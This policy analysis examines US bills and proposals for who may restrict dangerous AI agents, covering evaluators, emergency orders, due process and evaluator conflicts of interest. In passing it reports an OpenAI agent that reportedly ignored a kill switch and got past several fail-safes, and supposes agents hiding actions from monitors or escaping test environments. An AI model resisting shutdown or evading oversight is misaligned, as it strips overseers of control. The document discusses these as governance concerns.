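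Illinois's SB 315 appears to check compliance more strictly than California law by requiring outside audits of the largest developers. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own safety rules, which the company's own report may not. But an audit leads to a report and perhaps a penalty, not an order to withdraw the model.

Congress may override some of these laws. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, released around the time of the June executive order, that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

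## Who should hold the power to restrict

The Commerce Department could restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 only because Congress had given it export-control authority for other purposes. Members of Congress, Anthropic and several think tanks have proposed clearer arrangements, but they disagree about who should hold the power.

| Proposal | Who assesses the agent | Who can restrict it | Status in early December 2026 |
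|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA in effect, because developers must generally follow its recommendations | Introduced in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluator | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, now being rewritten |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
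| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluator | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not introduced |
| Atlantic Council proposal | Evaluation institute | A separate agency | Not a bill |
| Administration and Cato Institute | Developer, with voluntary outside tests | Developer | Current policy |

None of the bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

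Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. But President Trump can veto a bill, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

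Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. In September, WLRN reported that a revived AI safety bill from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had not yet been introduced. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

### The NSA as tester and gatekeeper

The American AI Security Act comes closest to letting an evaluator decide. The NSA would formally only advise, but developers would generally have to follow its advice before release, so the advice would in effect be binding.

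One advantage of this arrangement is that the people who know most about the danger would also decide what to do about it. The two analysts who disagreed about Mender, the invented coding agent, could not settle how hard real networks are to break into. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so it can probably answer that question better than a civilian regulator. It can also compare an agent with classified attack methods that outside evaluators don't know about.

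But the NSA's other work gives it a conflict of interest. A model that can find unknown software flaws may find some that the NSA uses for spying. Suppose Mender could find such a flaw in database software that hospitals use. The NSA might recommend that Harrow, Mender's developer, stop Mender from searching that kind of code. Harrow couldn't tell whether the agency was protecting hospitals or its own access, and the hospitals would keep using software that Mender could have helped repair. It would be safer for the NSA to report its findings to a civilian official who has no such flaw to protect.

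The bill's sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, had earlier proposed something milder. In September they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions, according to WLRN. These guidelines would help a company control its own agents but would not let NIST stop anyone from releasing one.

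### A cabinet secretary advised by licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce and much of the assessment to private companies. Under the text before the US House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their tests, their staff's qualifications and how they would get developers to correct deficiencies.

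Only the largest developers would need an IVO. These are companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would choose a licensed IVO and give it access to records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. OpenAI, by contrast, had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it.

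If the IVO finds that Harrow's filters are weak and recommends better ones, Harrow has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendation. The IVO then has a week to judge whether that is adequate. Harrow faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't answer, but the bill sets no clear penalty for answering and then leaving the filters as they are. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might close this gap, depending on how she reads the phrase. Otherwise, the IVO's recommendations have about the same force as those of the NTSB, which can only require a reply.

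The Secretary's emergency power covers only an imminent catastrophic risk, so a serious but smaller danger may lead only to another report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government could see a lot but "only act on large events". The power to order a specific correction, such as better filters, would suit most test findings better than the power to suspend the whole model.

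In an emergency, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule her. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The Under Secretary is his appointee, so she would need some courage to contradict him in writing.

The main attraction of this arrangement is that one person, the Secretary, would clearly be responsible if they ignored a referral and a disaster followed. It also lets evaluators specialise in testing while a government department handles the legal and political consequences. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised the bill for setting "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in place of different rules in fifty states, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

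The main objection is that the Secretary is a politician in charge of a department that promotes American business. He could spare a company the administration likes or punish one it dislikes. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary who signed the order against Fable 5, never explained what evidence supported it. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia that Commerce agents suspected of smuggling. The agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

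The bill limits this danger by making the Secretary's emergency order the only way anyone in the federal government, including the President, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason. In June, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. He could probably give that reason again, because it doesn't depend on the kind of catastrophe the bill defines.

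### Trahan's revisions and the power of the states

On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision changes how much power the states would keep.

The July text bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In a summary published with the text, the Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. The text also bars states from adopting catastrophic-risk rules that require developers to get approval before releasing a model. No state could therefore create its own licence, even if the Secretary never used his emergency power.

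The November revision would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. New York might then restore the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models, which its governor removed. The revision's effect depends largely on how the final text defines "more protective", and a developer would dispute the definition in court.

Technology companies want a single federal standard, and their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A stronger objection to state power is that a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest state could in effect restrict it for the whole country. But state power protects the public if a Secretary is unwilling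 to restrict anyone. Which concern matters more depends on how often one expects federal officials to fail to impose restrictions when they should.

Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

### A security department that acts after incidents

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year.

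The Secretary could order a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability before resorting to a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order on its own computers, and officials could verify compliance through audits and inspections. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators find out what went wrong.

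An agent that gets into a power company's network creates the kind of emergency that CISA exists to handle. CISA already works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems, and has more contacts among them than Commerce does, so it could warn the likely victims while the developer shut the agent down.

However, the bill gives capability evaluations almost no role. If an evaluator showed that Mender could take over a power grid, Homeland Security would still have to wait for an incident before acting. After an incident, officials would have to judge technical questions, such as whether the model had hidden its actions from a monitoring system. They would need people who can read a model's logs, or help from the evaluators that the bill leaves out.

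An order to shut down an agent also works only if the developer's shutdown switch works. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. The bill sensibly requires companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, but someone still has to test it before an emergency.

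Choosing between Homeland Security and Commerce partly means choosing between two likely mistakes. Homeland Security will tend to restrict too much, because people will blame it for an attack but few will notice the useful products it kept off the market. Commerce will tend to restrict too little, because it hears constantly from companies that lose sales.

The two bills may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make any other federal restriction unenforceable if it was based on an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law authorizing it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was void, and the department could reply that it was responding to an incident that had already happened. Congress should prevent that dispute by adding one cross-reference, because otherwise a court might have to resolve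 it while an agent was still running.

### A judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce officials who concluded that a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. If it had been law in June, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale until the Commerce Department persuaded a judge, though the government might still have argued that export controls were a separate matter. Tom's Hardware reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contains "sensible policies".

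The design is nevertheless a reasonable response to the June order. A federal judge serves for life and does not answer to the President, so a company that has quarrelled with the administration can expect a fairer hearing. Officials would have to show their evidence before the restriction began, which would discourage them from acting on a phone call. The Justice Department already has to persuade a federal judge when it wants to block a merger.

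Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so speed is a smaller problem than proof. A judge would have to decide whether a risk was imminent, and test results provide only part of the evidence for that. A judge with no training in the subject might hear from both of the analysts who disagreed about Mender, and Harrow could probably afford more persuasive experts than the government. If the judge was unsure, Commerce would lose and the agent would stay on the market.

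A merger also gives a court more time, since the government can usually sue before the companies combine. But an agent may already be working in thousands of networks when the government asks a court to restrict it. Letting an official act first and a judge review the order afterwards keeps much of the protection against abuse, and it puts the burden of delay on the company instead of the potential victims. Putting that burden on the victims would be hard to justify when the danger could kill more than 50 people.

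### An institute that makes findings and an agency that enforces them

The Atlantic Council's proposal would have a public evaluation institute make the finding about a model and another public agency enforce it. American law divides responsibility for regulating addictive drugs similarly.

Separating testing from enforcement lets each body hire the people it needs. Good testers are mostly engineers, while enforcement needs lawyers and inspectors, and few organisations manage both groups well. The split also has a public body make the finding, instead of a private one that depends on developers for its income.

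The weak point is how the institute's finding binds the enforcing agency. A hostile or timid agency can make the institute's work useless if it is allowed to reject the finding. If the agency must accept it, developers will direct their lawyers and lobbyists at the institute, which then effectively becomes a regulator.

A compromise is to require the agency to accept only what the tests verifiably showed and let it choose the remedy. This still requires an institute with enough money to test properly. CAISI, the obvious American candidate, would probably need a much larger budget to cover every leading model.

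### No government gate

The administration's official position is that models should not need government approval. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of the 2 June executive order would have given the government access to new models for 90 days, and that the final version reduced this to a maximum of 30. David Sacks, who advised the President on AI, called the reduction "a game changer" because developers could cooperate without delaying their releases. He understood the order to cover only models with a major advance in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

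The Cato Institute also prefers voluntary standards. Supporters argue that officials know less about the technology than developers do, and that binding restrictions would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, because releasing a dangerous agent risks lawsuits and the loss of customers.

Those reasons are weakest for the worst harms. A company that causes $100 billion in damage can't pay for it, so part of the risk falls on other people. A careful company can also lose customers to a careless one.

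Calling this position "no gate" is also a problem because, after the June order, developers have to consider that the government may stop them even though no law requires approval. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it had not been published by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

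Anyone who wants no gate should therefore want a law that removes the government's improvised powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is a start, but it would also have to cover export controls. Without such a law, companies face a gate without published rules, which is worse for them than a published standard and gives the public little assurance of safety.

### Should evaluators ever decide?

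AISI, CAISI and METR test models but have no power to restrict them. There is a serious argument for keeping it that way, and each of its claims is partly right. The first is that good testing depends on developers' cooperation, which would end if findings led to orders. The second is that tests cannot determine how much danger is acceptable, and that whoever decides this for the public should answer to voters.

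Evaluators depend on cooperation today only because they have no legal right of access, which a law can create. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing by the Energy Department a condition of release and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer for refusing to give its IVO access, and the EU already has similar powers.

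A legal right of access lets an evaluator test a model without the developer's consent, but it doesn't ensure the developer's help. The developer's engineers know which scaffold and settings get the best performance from the model. If they answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, the evaluator may report a success rate of 5% for an agent that could reach 40%.

Whether binding findings would destroy that goodwill depends on what the developer has to lose. Suppose a voluntary test would reveal flaws, and fixing them early is worth $3 million to Harrow. Harrow also sees a 10% chance that the findings will lead to an order costing it $50 million. The expected cost of $5 million exceeds the benefit, so Harrow does not invite the testers. If refusing access cost Harrow $1 million a day, a month's refusal would cost $30 million, and Harrow would let them in.

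The example also shows that separating the evaluator from the decision-maker does little to preserve cooperation, because Harrow fears the $50 million order no matter who signs it. If the evaluator must refer its finding to a Secretary who acts on nine referrals out of ten, the expected cost falls only to $4.5 million, and Harrow still keeps the testers out. Cooperation is safe only if the finding doesn't reach the regulator, which is roughly how AISI works now, but then the regulator doesn't learn about the danger.

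The June order offers some hard-to-interpret evidence on this point. Anthropic had invited the government to test its models and then lost them, but it responded by promising closer cooperation. A company that needs the government's goodwill may offer more cooperation out of fear, but it may also become more careful about what it writes down. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its staff now discuss dangerous findings less freely.

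No experiment shows how many break-ins a year are acceptable, so that decision does depend on values. But a legislature can make it in advance by setting a capability threshold, and the evaluator would then only have to report whether an agent had crossed it.

The FRONTIER Act leaves it to a private IVO, rather than the Secretary, to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk. That is a highly political judgment, and the Secretary answers to an elected president. It would make more sense for the IVO to report capabilities and the reliability of the safeguards, and for the Secretary to weigh those findings against the benefits.

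Accountability to voters is also a less decisive test than it seems. Judges do not answer to voters, yet Anthropic's draft would let a judge decide, and few people object to judges stopping mergers. A cabinet secretary answers to voters only through the President, and voters can't judge a decision whose evidence they never see. On paper, Lutnick was more accountable than any evaluator, but he gave the public less information than METR does when it publishes a result. It matters at least as much that elected officials can reverse the decision.

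The argument supports keeping evaluators away from lasting and complicated decisions, but not from all decisions. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of part of a mine as soon as they find an imminent danger. Few people would want an inspector who has just measured explosive gas to have to recommend an evacuation and wait for someone else to order it. The law gives inspectors a right of entry, so they don't need the owner's consent, and their order covers only the dangerous area.

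An evaluator could have a comparable power over AI agents. If testers saw an agent break out of its test environment, they could order the developer to stop that run. If they verified that an agent with its safeguards on had crossed a legal threshold, they could impose a narrow restriction for a few days, until an official took over. If the alarm was false, the developer would lose a few days' work or sales. The official should decide on longer restrictions, because those require a judgement about benefits, rivals and the public's tolerance of risk.

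### Who pays the evaluator

Giving evaluators more influence also gives developers more reason to sway them. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers could pay the bodies that assess them. Similar arrangements have failed before, with Boeing's certification staff and with the notified body that certified defective breast implants. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

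The usual safeguard is to forbid payment that depends on the result. Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft contains this rule. The US House of Representatives text applies the rule to yearly audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For IVOs, the text leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

Such a rule does not remove the financial pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year in profit from Harrow, whatever it reports, and expects to keep the contract for eight more years, for a total of $32 million. If an honest but harsh report would halve the chance that Harrow keeps the contract, it would cost the evaluator $16 million on average. Suppose also that a lenient report, if exposed, would cost the evaluator its licence, worth $100 million. The evaluator would then make more money by being lenient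 if the chance of exposure is below 16%.

An IVO would have few potential customers, because only a small number of companies are large enough to need one. Losing a customer could therefore mean losing a large part of its income. Victims would also be unlikely to sue it, since the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable because no small testing firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but the immunity removes a threat that keeps other professionals careful.

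The threat of losing its licence would therefore have to be the main check on an IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to pad reports with every conceivable warning, which could make important findings hard to notice.

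Congress would also receive a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* treats this as a sign that the drafters remember the lessons of finance. The report would help Congress notice a general problem, but it would probably come too late to correct a lenient assessment of a particular agent.

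It would be more effective to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Anthropic's policy paper suggested assigning the best-rated ones at random. The government could also collect fees from developers and pay the evaluators itself. This would not need a new system for collecting fees, because the FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect them from large developers to pay for their registration. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, and could use it to have a second IVO repeat some of the first one's tests. That would make a lenient report more likely to be exposed.

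Public payment also carries a risk, because an administration could reward evaluators who find what it wants. Officials can also apply pressure through dismissals, and the EPA's leadership has twice dismissed every member of its clean air committee. Fixed terms and random assignment would reduce this pressure too, because officials could not choose the evaluator for a particular company or easily remove that evaluator.

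A public fund would also make more evaluators available. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so if developers paid for evaluations, it would have to change that policy or work for free. If a fund paid instead, METR could assess the same models and keep its policy, provided the Under Secretary considered METR's free access to those models compatible with independence.

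## What process should precede and follow a restriction

Officials who can restrict AI agents will sometimes restrict a harmless one. Good procedure makes this mistake less common and helps officials correct it sooner, but most of the steps take time, and a dangerous agent may stay in use while officials complete them. In the hypothetical Mender case, one analyst expected 0.72 break-ins a month. If she was right, two months of procedure before a restriction would allow one or two more break-ins.

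| Element | What it protects | Delay if it comes before the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Company and customers from a sudden shutdown | Hours or days |
| Written finding | Company and public from a decision without reasons | About a day |
| Disclosure of evidence | Company from a mistaken test | Days, or months if the evidence is classified |
| Chance to fix the fault | Customers from losing a useful product | Days or weeks |
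| Hearing | Company from an official who knows only one side | Weeks |
| Burden of proof on the government | Company from having to prove its agent harmless | Time for more tests |
| Time limit | Company from a temporary order that never ends | None |
| Conditions for lifting | Company from demands that keep changing | Hours |
| Court review | Company from an official who exceeds his powers | Days to months |
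| Reports to the legislature | Public from secret use of the power | None |

Every order, however urgent, should include the elements that take little time, such as a statement of why the agent is dangerous and what would make it safe enough. An official who can't write that statement in a day probably doesn't know what it should say. The slower elements, mainly the hearing and court review, can often wait until the restriction is in force.

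It is harder to decide whether the developer should get a chance to fix the fault before the restriction takes effect. If a regulator tells Harrow on Monday that Mender's filters miss a certain kind of request, and Harrow can block those requests by Wednesday, waiting two days saves 200,000 programmers from losing their tool. But two days may be too long to wait if criminals are already exploiting the gap.

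### When the Constitution lets the government act first

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of limits on AI research and releases, concludes that rules requiring government approval may raise due process issues. Courts usually expect some kind of hearing before the government takes something away, but three Supreme Court cases show how much an agency may postpone.

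In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits after an exchange of letters and offered him a full hearing only later. The Supreme Court allowed this after weighing three things: how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to lead to a mistake (and how much another step would help), and how much of a burden that step would put on the government. Eldridge could answer in writing before the payments stopped, the decision rested largely on doctors' reports, and he would receive the missed payments if he won.

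In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had seized shipments of a food supplement eleven times without a hearing, mainly because they thought the sales booklet misled buyers. The US Supreme Court held that officials could seize the goods before a hearing, and that the company could not sue separately over their initial judgement, because a court would hear the whole dispute before the government could take the goods permanently.

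*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a law that required inspectors to stop a mine at once if it immediately endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Mining companies objected that inspectors made mistakes. The Court upheld the law because it set specific standards for inspectors and let mine owners ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

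Under these cases, courts would probably uphold an emergency order against an AI agent if a prompt hearing followed. The *Mathews* factors still favour a short written exchange before the order when there is time. Unlike Eldridge, who could recover his benefits, a developer usually cannot recover lost sales from the government. Mistakes may also be common. In the earlier invented example, six in seven positive tests came from harmless agents. A day or two of argument can help because a developer can quickly check whether weaker models do the same thing.

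### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the US House of Representatives, divides an emergency restriction into a provisional order and a final order. The process starts with a referral from an IVO, which must make it within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or on the Secretary of Commerce's own initiative.

To issue a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. He must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, he must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. The order must describe the danger, the restriction, the time for compliance, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any fix that would remove the risk.

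He may restrict only certain users or uses, or make the restriction depend on particular safeguards. For example, he could suspend Mender only for customers who have switched off the approval step. This would usually be better than a full suspension, and customers could restore their own access by switching the step back on.

A provisional order expires after at most 45 days. The developer may ask for a hearing in the first ten days, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. He must hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal procurement rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary either reviews his own order or picks the officer who does. An independent hearing judge would add little delay and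 make the hearing more useful.

A **final order** requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and can be issued only while a provisional order is in force. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. A first restriction, including the provisional order, can therefore last 135 days before it needs renewal.

Before he makes a final finding, the Secretary must conduct a technical assessment using his published methods for judging such risks, but only if he has published any. This gives a Secretary who wants to keep his discretion a reason not to publish methods. Congress could remove that reason by requiring an assessment in every case.

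**Court review.** A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts must expedite the case, and the district court must set a schedule within ten days. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the judge examines whether the Secretary reasoned properly, much as in the ozone case. The order stays in force during review unless the court suspends it.

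Disobeying an order while challenging it isn't realistic, because the penalty is up to $10 million a day and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The weakest part of the design is that courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one. The only exception is a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions court review but not this limit. A Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it before a judge. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days without sales is long enough to make many companies settle.

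*Ewing* allowed officials to act before a court hearing, but in that case a court would eventually hear the dispute. AI restrictions may never get such a hearing, so Congress could let a judge review any provisional order still in force after two weeks.

### The Fable 5 order under these rules

The Commerce Department's restriction on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and users were without the model for 19. Neither the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders nor the 30-day limit that the Atlantic Council proposes for any emergency order would have restored access sooner.

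| Step | June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Atlantic Council proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Calls from about 1 p.m., order at 5:21 p.m. | Notice and a chance to fix the fault, or written reasons for skipping them | Notice period in published criteria |
| Finding | A stated risk without an explanation of the evidence | Preliminary basis at once, full finding before a final order | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm |
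| Evidence for the company | Spoken only, according to Anthropic | Everything the Secretary relied on, at a hearing | No specific rule |
| Report to Congress | No known requirement that applied | By 15 June | By 14 June |
| Conditions for lifting | None in the order | In the order | No specific rule |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | 27 July at the latest | 12 July, unless renewed with new evidence |

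The FRONTIER Act would first have changed the grounds for the restriction, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The results Amazon's researchers got from the model fell far short of that, but Lutnick could have pointed to the much greater abilities that its safeguards held back, and that might have been enough for a preliminary determination. He would have had trouble defending it at a hearing unless the government had evidence that it has not made public.

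The notice requirement would have changed less than it seems. Officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic before the order arrived, and the bill sets no minimum period, so even a 90-minute ultimatum might count as a chance to fix the fault. A minimum of, say, 24 hours, which the Secretary could shorten only by giving written reasons, would strengthen the requirement.

Written conditions for lifting the order would probably have made the biggest practical difference. Lutnick would have had to either write the reported demand for unbreakable safeguards into the order, where experts could have challenged it, or choose a condition Anthropic could meet. Anthropic's engineers would have known on the first evening what they had to build.

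The hearing would have come too late. If Anthropic had asked for one on Monday 15 June, Secretary Lutnick would have had until 15 July to decide, two weeks after users got the model back. Applying to lift the order would have been quicker, because he would have had to answer within 14 days, by 29 June. That was one day before he lifted it.

Congress would have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days, whereas four House members had to write to Lutnick for the technical evaluations. The public would have waited longer. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so people outside the government would have read his official reasons for the first time on about 30 June. And the customer who sued on 23 June would have had no court to go to. (The export-control statute already excludes most ordinary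 court review, so this is less of a loss than it sounds.)

The bill also has a slower route for less urgent problems. If an IVO learns something that undermines its earlier assessment, it has seven days to report it. The developer then has seven days to answer, and the IVO has another seven to judge the answer. If Anthropic's IVO had concluded on 11 June, when officials heard about the jailbreak, that its assessment was undermined, its opinion on Anthropic's fix would have been due by 2 July. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale throughout, and the independent judgement would have taken about as long as the shutdown did. That is a good argument for the slower route when the demonstrated harm is small.

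The Atlantic Council's rules would probably have prevented the order. They would let Commerce's export-control bureau act only on a written finding from CAISI, the government's testing body, and only against broad, ongoing harm. Nobody has publicly shown that Fable 5 was doing such harm. But requiring harm to be "ongoing" would also stop officials from acting against an agent that had just shown it could take over a power grid and had not yet done so. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "present or impending", is better here.

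The Atlantic Council would send the report to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress. This is better than the FRONTIER Act's choice of the commerce and judiciary committees, because the intelligence committees are the ones used to judging classified evidence.

Commerce might still have avoided every one of these steps by relying on the danger of foreign military intelligence instead.

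### Secret criteria and classified evidence

The executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a classified test, and the NSA decides which models are covered. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government has entered the development process before models reach the public. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that the order does not explain how the test will work. The designation has no binding consequences for now, but a law that does restrict models could easily adopt the same method.

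There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing the NSA's tasks would spoil the test and might reveal which attacks the agency considers feasible or which flaws it knows about.

The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around." It wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the line between a bug the company can patch and a national emergency, the notice period, and the appeal process. Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect, because if officials restrict one company's model and leave a rival's alone, outsiders cannot tell whether the two models differed.

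The case for secrecy is mostly about the tasks, while the case for publication is about the threshold, so the two conflict less than they appear to. Congress could publish a rule that covers any agent able to take over a defended company network with its safeguards on. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the rule, and the NSA could still keep its test network secret. If the threshold itself would reveal something sensitive, such as a particular kind of flaw in missile software, a short classified annex could cover it. The *Hodel* decision supports publishing the rest, since the Court relied on the law's specific standards when it let inspectors act first.

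Secret evidence against a particular company is a separate problem. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a company with Chinese owners to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but no right to see the classified evidence. An AI developer could probably expect the same treatment, which would protect it fairly well against a restriction based on a published jailbreak but hardly at all against one based on an intelligence report.

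The FRONTIER Act seems to offer more. At a hearing, the Secretary must hand over "all information" he relied on. The bill allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress, but it makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. Officials will probably ask for one before the bill passes. Without it, a Secretary might leave an important secret out of his reasons, or hold back a justified order to protect a source.

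A better exception would let experts with security clearances examine the evidence on the company's behalf, much as outside experts can read unredacted files in the EU. Clearances can take months, and many of the engineers who know a model best are foreign citizens who normally can't get them, so the government would have to clear a group of independent experts in advance. These experts could tell a judge whether the secret test showed what the Secretary claimed, even if they couldn't explain their reasons to the company.

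### How a restriction should end

A restriction should end once a test shows that the danger has ended. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend development as well as sales, and his order covers modified versions of the model unless he provides otherwise. Covering modified versions stops Harrow from retraining Mender slightly and selling it under another name. But an order that suspended all work on Mender would also stop Harrow from building better safeguards, so it should exempt that work and the tests.

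Repeating the test that caused the restriction is not enough to justify lifting it, because a repair may block only the known technique. The same doubt applied to Anthropic's new classifier. Testers need to try new techniques, and the order should state in advance the maximum number that may succeed.

Suppose the condition for lifting the order on Mender is strong evidence that fewer than 1% of new attempts get through. As with failed hacking runs, that takes 299 blocked attempts in a row. If Harrow's new filters miss only 0.1% of attempts, they still have about a 26% chance of failing this test, so Harrow should get another one. But filters that miss 1% of attempts have a 5% chance of passing each test, and about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. A sensible rule would allow a new test only after Harrow has changed the filters, or would count the attempts from all the tests together.

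The government should have to show that an agent is dangerous before restricting it for long, and verified successes can show this. It then makes sense to shift the burden of proof to the developer, who is in the best position to show that its repair works. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary at the first hearing but doesn't state who bears it when a developer applies to have the order lifted.

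The developer should normally pay for the test, since it built the faulty safeguard and earns money once the restriction ends. The cost is small, about $50,000 for 299 runs at $168 each, the median for one model on AISI's hardest range. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check whether a very large developer has carried out a correction, presumably at the developer's expense. Smaller developers can also receive emergency orders, but they have no IVO, and the bill doesn't provide another tester for them.

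The law should also set a deadline for starting the test, because delay costs a developer far more than the test itself. The fee for the test could go through the same kind of public fund that would pay other evaluators. If a hearing finds that the order was unjustified from the start, the government should refund the fee.

If the government misses its deadline, the law can either lift the restriction or keep it in force. Under the surface-mining law in *Hodel*, an order that stops a mine expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire at the end of each period if the government hasn't acted, but the Act has no rule for when the Secretary ignores an application to lift an order. The order would then stay in force until it lapsed.

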